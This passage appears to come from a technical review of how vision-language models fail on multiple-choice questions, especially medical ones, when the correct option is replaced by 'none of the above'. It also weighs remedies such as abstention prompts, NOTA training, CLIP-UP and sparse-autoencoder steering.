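| Flips missed | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| Stable answers not flagged | 60.0 | 28.0 |
| Flips among unflagged answers | 13% | 51% |

With NOTA added, the threshold catches about 63% of the flips and cuts the risk from 25% without screening to 13% among unflagged answers, which would be useful. With the answer withheld, the threshold catches only about half of the flips, and an unflagged answer still has about a 51% chance of failing, compared with 60% without screening.

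A lower threshold doesn't solve the problem. Catching 90% of the flips in the withheld-answer test would also mean flagging 77% of the stable answers. Only about 15 of the 100 answers would be left unflagged, and about 40% of those would still flip.

The assumption of normal distributions is rough, because label NLL can't go below 0 and many answers probably lie close to 0. The measured AUROC of 64.8% also has a margin of error of about 4 points. Neither problem is large enough to make uncertainty on the original question a dependable screen for failures when the correct answer is withheld.

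According to the body of the clinical study, baseline uncertainty is not yet a reliable predictor of individual flips. The abstract overstates this result when it says that baseline uncertainty "reliably anticipates" which predictions will collapse. The two distributions are 0.54 standard deviations apart, so they overlap by 79%. A sample of 790 answers is easily large enough to show that their averages differ, but a single score rarely shows which group an answer belongs to.

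The test is also hard to apply in practice because it covers only answers that were originally correct, and a user doesn't know which ones those are. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 53% of the original questions wrong, so a doctor who trusted every low-uncertainty answer would also accept many ordinary errors. Developers with labelled questions know which answers are correct, but they can also remove the correct option and see which answers flip, so baseline uncertainty saves them little more than a second run of the model.

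### Group sizes that don't fit

The appendix of the clinical study lists how many answers fell into each group, and these counts don't match the classification results. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B in the added-option test, the appendix lists 82 flips among 598 initially correct answers, or 13.7%, but the classification results give a flip rate of 25.1%.

The counts add up to 1,184 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 2,618 for MedGemma-4B, so they can't come from the 1,680 questions of the main benchmark. They also contradict the reported accuracy. The appendix lists only 82 flips for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 94 wrong answers that became right, so its accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point when NOTA was added, but its reported accuracy fell by 6.8 points. The appendix tables probably come from a different set of questions, perhaps an earlier run, and the flip rate of 25.1% is more credible.

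This also casts doubt on the largest group difference in the paper. On Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the baseline sample consistency of flips was reportedly 441% above the average of all initially correct answers, or 5.4 times that average. This is impossible if a quarter of the answers flip, because the flips could then average at most four times the overall figure, even if every stable answer had an uncertainty of 0. The group averages for the added-option test are therefore good evidence of the direction of the differences but not of their size.

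In the withheld-answer test, the appendix lists 384 flips among 627 initially correct answers (61.2%), close to the 60.0% in the classification results.

### Would the same answers change anyway?

The NOTA option may have little to do with why fragile answers change. A model that guesses correctly will be uncertain, and it might choose a different answer if asked the same question again. Baseline uncertainty would then predict flips only because it identifies lucky guesses, which also limit how well any score can rank errors.

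The obvious control is to ask the unchanged question again and count how many correct answers change. Fazla and colleagues describe no such control, but they already have most of the data for one. They have up to 40 responses to each original question, and splitting each set in half would show how often the most common option changes by chance.

Without that control, a rough calculation shows how much guessing could explain. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-72B either knows an answer or guesses among four options. To get 47 of 100 questions right, it must know about 29 and guess 18 correctly. If it guesses again when NOTA becomes a fifth option, 80% of those 18 answers will change. That is about 14 flips among 47 correct answers, or 30%, compared with the 25% observed. Lucky guesses alone could therefore account for every flip on this model in the added-option test.

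The same calculation fails for Molmo-72B, where it predicts that 49% of the correct answers will flip, but only 12% did. The model's guesses must be largely repeatable, perhaps because it slightly prefers one option, which wins the vote among 40 responses each time. So guessing explains some of the flips in the added-option test, but the number varies by model.

Guessing can't explain all the flips in the withheld-answer test. On the same assumptions, lucky guesses make up 38% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's correct answers. Even if all of them flipped, more than a third of the answers it knew would also have to flip to reach the observed 60%. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence in text models, which often failed to choose NOTA even on questions they had answered correctly in every order of the options.

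A simple example shows why baseline uncertainty works less well here. Suppose a model gives each option a weight and chooses the option with the highest weight. Once the correct option is removed, the model is right only if it gives NOTA more weight than any wrong option. The table shows three original answers, with an assumed NOTA weight of 0.15 for each.

| Weights on the original question | Label NLL | Strongest wrong option | Result with NOTA at 0.15 |
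|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Chooses NOTA |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 | Chooses NOTA |
| 0.70, 0.27, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.27 | Flips |

The most confident answer survives, as H2 predicts. The other two have the same baseline uncertainty but different outcomes, because Label NLL ignores how the remaining probability is spread. The weight of NOTA matters even more. At a weight of 0.01, all three answers would flip, and at 0.30 all three would survive. No score computed on the original question measures this weight, because NOTA isn't one of the options. A score based on the strongest wrong option might predict flips better than Label NLL, but it wouldn't measure NOTA's weight either. None of the eight scores in the clinical study isolates the strongest wrong option.

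### Rewording the question

If an answer is fragile because another is nearly as probable, low confidence should also predict changes unrelated to NOTA. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, tested this with yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether an image shows fluid around the lungs. They asked each question once, computed the entropy of the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and then asked about five reworded versions. They counted a flip if the answer to any reworded version differed from the original answer, whether or not the original was correct.

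The main model was a version of MedGemma-4B trained to answer reworded questions consistently. On 861 questions from PadChest, a dataset from a different site than the training images, it was 91.4% accurate and flipped its answer on 114 (13.2%). Entropy predicted these flips with an AUROC of 82.3%. The AUROC was 82.1% on 196 questions from the dataset used for training, and about 83% for a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B.

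These values are close to the 81.4% that Label NLL achieved for the original MedGemma-4B in the added-option test. The withheld-answer test gave only 66.8% for that model. The two studies differ in many ways, but the comparison fits the idea that baseline uncertainty predicts failure well after small disturbances and less well when the correct option is removed.

The link is easy to see when there are only two possible answers. The model computes a number for "yes" and one for "no", and the difference between them (the margin) determines the probabilities. A probability of 0.94 for "yes" corresponds to a margin of 2.75, and 0.55 to a margin of 0.20. Suppose a new wording lowers both margins by 1. The first answer is still "yes", with a probability of 0.85, but the second becomes "no", because the probability of "yes" drops to 0.31. The answer that changed had an entropy of 0.69 under the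 original wording, almost the maximum, compared with 0.23 for the answer that stayed the same.

Some link between entropy and flips is therefore expected in this setting, as Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge, and they present the strength of that link as their finding. When the model declined the most uncertain 20% of questions, its error rate on the rest fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. Declining those questions removed roughly 60% of all flips. Averaging ten runs with small random changes to the model gave no practical gain in detecting errors over a single run.

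Some rewordings change the correct answer. "Is there a fracture?" and "Can you rule out a fracture?" have opposite answers, so a switch from "yes" to "no" may be correct. The researchers used labels on the reworded questions to exclude such cases. This removed only seven of the 114 flips, and the AUROC barely changed, at 82.7%. However, a clinician had individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions.

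A poor model can also have a high AUROC. LLaVA-RAD-7B without further training answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions. Its few flips were among its least confident answers, so entropy predicted them with an AUROC of 95%. The clinical study has similar cases, such as Molmo-72B, which had the highest AUROC for flips in both tests but was only 35.2% accurate.

Giving stable answers is different from giving correct ones. Before the consistency training, MedGemma-4B was 78.7% accurate on PadChest, but at least one rewording changed its answer for 74% of the questions.

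Whether rewording a question flips the answer depends on the kind of rewording as well as the model's confidence. *PSF-Med* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the reworded questions, found that flip rates differed by a factor of 11 between medical VLMs. Replacing single words caused the fewest flips. Switching between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding caused the most, even though the meaning stayed the same. An answer's uncertainty on the original question shows how close it is to flipping, but not how strongly a particular rewording will affect it.

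### Option order, labels and image changes

Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, measured how much small changes to a prompt change the uncertainty estimate. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B an image with four descriptions, two true and two false, and asked for a true one. They changed one feature at a time: the phrasing, the order or labels of the options, or the image's shape, rotation or noise. They made ten variants of each change and used the average over the variants as an estimate without the bias of a single prompt.

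The less confident GPT-4o was in the true descriptions, the more its uncertainty depended on the prompt. This held for all six prompt changes on both datasets, and the order of the options had the strongest effect. On one dataset, an answer with a confidence of 0.5 shifted by about 0.3 nats more than one with a confidence of 1. Qwen2-VL-72B mostly showed the same pattern, though much more weakly, but its pattern reversed for option labels on both datasets, with confident answers shifting more.

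Liu and colleagues define confidence as the total probability of the true descriptions, so a model that confidently picks a false description counts as having low confidence. They report similar results with entropy in place of confidence, but their entropy also groups the true descriptions together. Both measures therefore require knowing which descriptions are true, which limits what the results imply for users.

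They also found that a single prompt usually made the model look more certain than the average over many prompts, especially where the model was least confident. So a single prompt understates uncertainty most for the fragile answers. Repeating the same prompt doesn't correct this. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of entropy for errors was 74.9% with one run and 74.1% with ten runs of the same prompt, but 81.2% when the researchers combined rephrased, reordered and relabelled prompts. Fazla and colleagues vary only the order of the options, using up to four orders, so their baseline scores may still understate the uncertainty of some answers that later flip.

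### When confident answers change too

Punctuation can change answers even when the model isn't uncertain. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven VLMs on five general benchmarks while varying only how the prompt presents the options. They combined four kinds of labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), four ways to set off the label (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways to separate the options, giving 48 formats with the same meaning. They also rotated the options, so the results don't reflect a preference for certain positions.

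In the worst case, a change of format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first place on one benchmark and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points. Nearly half of its answers or more must have switched between right and wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues report that low-confidence examples don't explain the changes in ranking.

They trace part of the problem to how the tokenizer splits the prompt. It may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so A never appears as its own token, although the model has to answer with it. Several models were less accurate in formats where this happened. It never happened with Gemma-3, whose accuracy varied the least. Such a fault can affect an answer regardless of how certain the model was under another format, so there is no obvious reason baseline uncertainty would predict it.

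Larger models aren't reliably safer. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy over the 48 formats on V\*Bench, a benchmark of high-resolution images.

| Model | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 81.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 32.3 | 36.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41.8 | 47.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 57.2 | 61.4 | 4.2 |
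| GPT-5.2-mini | 67.6 | 71.8 | 4.2 |

The larger Qwen model varied less than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model varied more. In seven of the 48 formats, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was more accurate than the 32B version.

These results are compatible with the link between low confidence and flips, because they concern the accuracy and ranking of whole models. Uncertain answers may still be the most likely to change when the format does. But the results show that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee stability. The clinical study used one format throughout, with letters in square brackets, so format changes can't have caused its flips. A hospital that measured baseline uncertainty with one template and then switched to another could see answers change even when their baseline uncertainty was low.

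## What helps to detect a missing answer?

Uncertainty scores give little warning that the correct option is missing, so several research groups have tried to make models themselves reject option lists that lack a correct answer. Their methods differ in what they change and how much access to the model they need.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking each option | The prompt | Text access |
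| Permission to abstain | The prompt | Text access |
| Training on NOTA questions | The model's weights | The weights and example questions |
| A signal from a second model | The model's input | Internal access and a little training |
| Feature steering | The model's internal activations | Internal access and a tool for reading them |
| A tuned uncertainty threshold | Which answers the system accepts | A score and labelled questions |

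Each of these can also do harm, because a model that rejects more lists will reject some that contain the correct answer.

### Checking each option

In their study of video questions, Wang and colleagues at Duke tested a step-by-step reasoning prompt that told models to analyze the video, compare each option with it, and choose NOTA if no other option was correct. The table shows results on Video-MME without and with this prompt, in percent except for the last row.

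| | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 67.0 → 63.9 | 65.3 → 63.1 |
| Chose the NOTA option when correct | 17.4 → 48.2 | 13.6 → 25.7 |
| Answered "none" when permitted | 16.2 → 49.9 | 6.5 → 18.6 |
| Answer length with the NOTA option (tokens) | 8 → 1,057 | 1 → 531 |

Even with the new prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B failed to detect about half of the missing answers, and InternVL3.5-8B did no better than random guessing among four options. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, Qwen3-VL-8B detected this in only 4.4% of cases, up from 0.7%.

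The reasoning itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. The new prompt also includes a reminder that every other option may be wrong, which the ordinary prompt for the NOTA option lacks, and this reminder could explain part of the gain. But the gains were about as large when the researchers permitted the answer "none" instead of listing it, and in that setup both prompts included a reminder.

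The new prompt may do more harm than the loss of 2 to 3 points in ordinary accuracy suggests, because the original questions had no NOTA option for a model to choose wrongly. The study doesn't report how often the prompt made a model choose NOTA when the correct answer was also listed.

Qwen3-VL-8B's answers became about 137 times as long, which makes each question much slower and more expensive to answer. Reasoning before answering also tends to make letter probabilities less reliable for predicting errors, so a hospital that adopted this prompt would have to retest its uncertainty score.

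### Permission to say "unknown"

*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) tested a much smaller change, adding a sentence to the prompt that allowed the answer "unknown". Six VLMs had to sort 3,000 everyday photographs into ten categories, such as dog and automobile. The correct option was missing for 1,200 of the photographs, which belonged to none of the categories.

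A second test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models had to classify each image as normal or abnormal, but a third of the 1,500 images were random line patterns. The table gives the percentage of images each model rejected. The percentages for valid images are calculated from the study's published precision and recall.

| Model | Photos outside the categories | Valid photos | Random lines | Real ECGs |
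|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72 | 0.4 | 31 | 7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 76 | 2 | 99 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78 | 0.4 | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97 | 1 | 97 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99 | 2 | 100 | 76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97 | 2 | 100 | 89 |

When models were permitted to reject photographs that fit none of the ten categories, the best three rejected at least 97% of them and wrongly rejected no more than about 2% of the others. These correct rejection rates are far higher than those for withheld answers, probably because the ten categories are broad and easy to rule out.

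Two of the models that did best on photographs rejected most of the real ECG recordings. Some of these rejections may reflect an inability to tell a normal ECG from an abnormal one, because the prompt also allowed "unknown" when a signal fitted neither category. But a tool that rejects 89% of valid recordings is of little use, even if it never accepts an invalid one.

Permission to reject images also helped with noisy photographs. As the noise increased, the models rejected more images and stayed much more accurate on the rest than they were without permission. Permission barely helped when the models sorted 5,000 images of galaxies into four shapes. Volunteers who had classified the same images disagreed about some of them. The models were less accurate on these disputed galaxies but rejected few of them. Wang and Nalisnick suspect that the models have too little knowledge of galaxies to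 recognize an ambiguous one.

### Captions as an advance test of abstention

To predict where permission will work, Wang and Nalisnick asked each model to describe the same image 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. They converted the captions into embeddings and computed

$$\text{caption diversity} = 1 - \text{average cosine similarity between pairs of captions}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when the captions differ in meaning. If three captions have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the diversity is 0.2.

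Diversity rose as the researchers added noise to photographs, and it was higher for images that the model later rejected. For galaxies, it stayed flat however much the volunteers disagreed. Flat diversity therefore suggests that the model doesn't recognize ambiguity in that kind of image, so permission to abstain is unlikely to help. Developers can run this check without correct answers, as long as they have images that vary in ambiguity. A hospital could create these by adding noise to its own scans.

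Caption diversity can't show that an option is missing, because the model writes the captions without seeing the answer options. The model could write 20 nearly identical captions for a sharp retinal photograph whether or not the correct grade was among the options.

### Training on questions without a correct option

Tam and colleagues trained a text model, LLaMA 3 8B, to handle NOTA better. They wrote each MMLU training question in three forms: the original, one with NOTA in place of the correct answer, and one with NOTA in place of a wrong answer. The model answered each form eight times, writing out its reasoning, and the researchers kept only the questions that received both right and wrong answers.

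They used these answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a correct response, and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the correct one more likely relative to the wrong one. They also trained a baseline on questions without NOTA. The table gives accuracy in percent on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions that weren't used in training.

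| Test | Baseline | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original questions | 63.2 | 62.5 | 63.6 |
| MMLU, NOTA correct | 28.5 | 49.5 | 57.7 |
| MMLU, NOTA wrong | 64.1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| GPQA, original questions | 31.3 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| GPQA, NOTA correct | 18.2 | 24.2 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, NOTA wrong | 39.0 | 34.9 | 30.0 |

(The text of the study gives 52.3% for supervised training when NOTA is correct, but that figure is the average of the two NOTA tests, 49.5% and 55.0%.)

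Direct preference optimization (DPO) doubled accuracy on MMLU when "none of the above" (NOTA) was correct and left accuracy on the original questions almost unchanged. But accuracy fell by 9.4 points when NOTA was an incorrect option. A developer who tested the trained model only on the original questions would miss this drop.

Part of the loss comes from the baseline's unfair advantage. Tam and colleagues found that the baseline avoids NOTA, so when NOTA replaces a wrong option, the model effectively guesses among three options instead of four. This raises the success rate of a blind guess from 25% to 33%. On GPQA, the baseline gained 7.7 points from this replacement, close to the expected 8.

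Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the correct answer is missing. On MMLU, DPO raises accuracy by 29.2 points when NOTA is correct and lowers it by 9.4 when NOTA is wrong. If every list of options included NOTA, DPO would improve overall accuracy only when the correct answer was missing from more than about 24% of the lists. A hospital might prefer the trained model even if correct answers were missing less often, because an unnecessary NOTA answer usually leads only to a review, whereas a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient.

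### A second opinion on image and text

Training can also give the model new information about how well each option fits the image. Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025), in *CLIP-UP*, take this information from CLIP, which matches images to texts by comparing their embeddings. Their method works in four steps:

1. Join the question to each option, for example "What color is the dress? Blue".
2. Compute an embedding of each joined text and one of the image, using a version of CLIP that is better at telling similar sentences apart.
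3. Multiply the image embedding by each text embedding, number by number. The products for each option form a list that adds up to the similarity between image and text.
4. Feed the lists for all options through a small trained layer, which turns them into one extra input for the VLM.

One option should match the image well if the correct answer is listed, and all of them should match poorly if it is missing. The extra input gives the VLM this comparison without changing its weights. In a fuller version, Vardi and colleagues also train a small set of added weights (LoRA) that receive the same signal.

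The method needs little data. Its training set for multiple choice contains 699 pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows results, in percent, on the benchmark by Miyai and colleagues. The paired score counts a pair only if the model gets both questions right. It is an average over three kinds of unanswerable question: those without the correct answer, with options that don't fit the question, or with the wrong image.

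| Method | InternVL3-8B, original | InternVL3-8B, pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | LLaVA-1.5-7B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 89.0 | 0.0 | 67.7 | 0.1 |
| Added option to reject | 88.8 | 60.1 | 66.0 | 38.1 |
| Instruction to reject | 86.4 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 31.4 |
| LoRA training without the signal | 86.3 | 71.6 | 62.6 | 50.3 |
| CLIP-UP, fuller version | 85.8 | 79.2 | 60.7 | 53.1 |

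On InternVL3-8B, most of the improvement came from a simple instruction, and CLIP-UP added another 9 points. On the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLIP-UP lowered ordinary accuracy by 7 points. Vardi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes reach a correct answer by eliminating the others, and that CLIP-UP discourages this. Some of the correct answers lost may therefore be ones the model didn't really know, but they did not test this.

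To find out how much the image-text signal contributes, Vardi and colleagues replaced it with the same input for every question. In the simpler version of CLIP-UP, this lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's paired score from 51.2% to 45.3%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the training rather than the signal. With the ordinary version of CLIP, the score was only 39.0%, lower than with the constant input, which carried no information. In medical use, a CLIP model that can't distinguish two grades of retinopathy might likewise make the VLM less reliable, but Vardi and colleagues did not test clinical images.

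### Steering internal features

A model may also have internal activity linked to rejecting a question, which a developer could strengthen. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) looked for such activity in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. At each layer, this model represents each token as 4,096 numbers, called activations, which are hard to interpret individually. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few active features from a set of 32,768. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts or behaviours.

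To find the relevant features, the researchers built 5,000 answerable questions about everyday images and 20,000 unanswerable ones. A quarter of the unanswerable questions lacked the correct option. The others had the wrong image, asked about an object not in the image, or made a false assumption. Every question offered "Unanswerable" as an option.

They kept only the questions the model handled correctly, then compared each feature's activity on unanswerable and answerable ones. They called features that were more active when the model rejected a question "abstention features" and those more active when it answered "commitment features". The final method uses three of each.

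While the model reads the prompt, the method changes its activations $h$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{h} = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_A - v_C)$$

Here $v_A$ is the sum of the directions of the abstention features, $v_C$ is the same for the commitment features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The gate $g$, between 0 and 1, limits the change on questions that look answerable. It depends on $u$, the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt:

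$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u-\tau)/T}}$$

The researchers set $\tau$ halfway between the average activity on rejected questions and on answered ones, and $T$ to a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical rejected question therefore gets a gate of 0.88 and a typical answered one gets 0.12. If the activity shows no sign that the model is rejecting a question, the method does little to make it do so.

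At layer 24, a single feature separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 99.8%, but the researchers had excluded unanswerable questions that the model failed to reject. The feature may therefore partly reflect the model's decision to choose "Unanswerable", and the model needs help in the cases where it does not make that decision.

### Results on absent answers

The table compares steering with simpler methods on questions that lack the correct answer. Values are percentages. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show what overall accuracy would be if 10% or 50% of the questions lacked the correct answer.

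| Method | Original questions | Absent answer noticed | Pairs | Overall, 10% absent | Overall, 50% absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.1 | 32.3 | 24.6 | 76 | 57 |
| Prompt to abstain | 75.7 | 56.1 | 37.7 | 74 | 66 |
| Higher score for NOTA | 77.9 | 46.3 | 37.5 | 75 | 62 |
| Dr. No | 80.4 | 40.9 | 30.2 | 76 | 61 |
| Dr. No and prompt | 75.1 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 74 | 68 |
| Threshold, semantic entropy | 68.1 | 66.8 | 36.9 | 68 | 67 |
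| Threshold, answer probability | 61.6 | 78.7 | 41.3 | 63 | 70 |

Dr. No barely reduced performance on the original questions but detected only 8.6 points more of the absent answers. A much simpler method, which adds a constant to the model's score for the NOTA option just before the model chooses, beat Dr. No's paired score by 7 points and requires no autoencoder. Setting a threshold on the answer's probability gave the highest paired score. For one-letter answers, this probability ranks questions exactly as Label NLL does.

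Steering did better on the other two kinds of question than on absent answers, at least compared with thresholds. When the image didn't match the question, its paired score was 57.6%, above the best threshold's 54.9%. When the options didn't fit the question, it scored 45.5%, below the best threshold's 49.4%. Hasanov and colleagues say steering brings its strongest gains on these two kinds. That isn't quite right when measured against the unchanged model, because steering gained 5.6 points for absent answers and only 4.2 for mismatched images.

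The features carry some information. Dr. No raised the average paired score over the three kinds from 38.4% without steering to 44.4%, while steering with randomly chosen features left it about the same, at 38.1%.

On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, steering raised the paired score for absent answers from 37.7% to 52.2%. The best threshold reached 54.9% but lowered accuracy on the original questions from 88.3% to 73.9%, whereas steering lowered it only to 82.3%. The case for steering is therefore stronger on this model. Steering also added only about 1% to the response time on LLaVA. But it needs a trained autoencoder and access to the model's activations, so a hospital couldn't use it with a model available only through a company's interface.

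The features can also serve as a warning before the model generates an answer, because the program can read them at the end of the prompt. This warning was strongest for mismatched options and images and weakest for absent answers. Hasanov and colleagues explain that when only the correct option is missing, the image and question still fit together and suggest an answer, so the model has to compare that answer with the listed options to detect the problem.

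### Why thresholds work better here

These results seem to contradict the clinical study, where uncertainty rose little when researchers withheld the correct answer and was often lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Several differences between the two studies can explain the discrepancy.

Hasanov and colleagues tuned each threshold to get the best paired score on a separate set of questions, many of them unanswerable. A hospital that has only ordinary questions can't tune thresholds this way. Fazla and colleagues did not tune any thresholds.

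The two studies also define success differently. In the clinical study, uncertain but correct NOTA answers pushed AUROC below 50%. Hasanov and colleagues count any rejected answer to an unanswerable question as a success, whichever option the model had chosen. An uncertain NOTA answer therefore counts as correct whether or not the threshold rejects it, so the reversed ranking does not lower the score. The threshold works as long as uncertainty is higher on the altered questions than on the original questions that the model answers correctly.

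Uncertainty is more likely to rise when the model could reliably answer the original question. LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B answered 81% of the original questions correctly in every order of the options, while the clinical models answered 34% to 47% of theirs correctly. If removing the correct option simply rescales the other probabilities, a model that gave that option 0.95 becomes more confident only if one other option had more than 95% of the remaining probability. For a model that gave it 0.50, more than half of the remainder is enough. This explanation fits both results, though neither study tested it.

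The threshold also works less well than its paired score suggests. It lowered accuracy on the original questions from 81.1% to 61.6%, losing about a quarter of the questions the model had answered correctly. The strict scoring exaggerates this loss, because a question counts as wrong if the threshold rejects even one ordering of its options. Still, prompting the model to abstain came within 4 points of the threshold's paired score and kept accuracy on the original questions 14 points higher. If only one list of options in ten lacked a correct answer, using the threshold would be worse overall than doing nothing.

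### Using the withheld-answer test as a check

A developer with labelled questions can run the withheld-answer test before choosing any of these remedies. The results from "none of the above" (NOTA) training show that the developer also needs answer lists where NOTA replaces a wrong option, to measure how often the model rejects a correct answer.

The altered questions also need checking. For their training set, Vardi and colleagues hand-picked only questions with exactly one correct option, because many benchmark questions ask for the best of several plausible options. They also created questions that ask which caption describes a photograph, with three clearly false captions.

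A doctor using the system can't withhold the correct answer without knowing what it is. Software could instead replace the model's own answer with NOTA and ask again. In the retinopathy example, if the model chose the mild grade, the second list would contain NOTA and the other three grades. The table shows how a model that judges the other options correctly would respond.

| First answer | Correct option on the first list? | Response after its removal |
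|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | NOTA |
| Wrong | Yes | The correct option |
| Wrong | No | NOTA |

The check can expose a wrong answer when the correct one is among the options, because the model switches to another diagnosis. But when the correct option is missing, the model responds as it would if its answer were right, so the check does not detect the failure.

Checking an answer by removing the model's choice would also raise many false alarms. When that choice is correct, removing it is the same as the withheld-answer test, which Qwen2.5-VL-72B failed on 60% of its correct clinical answers. A doctor who distrusted every answer that failed the check would reject those correct answers too.
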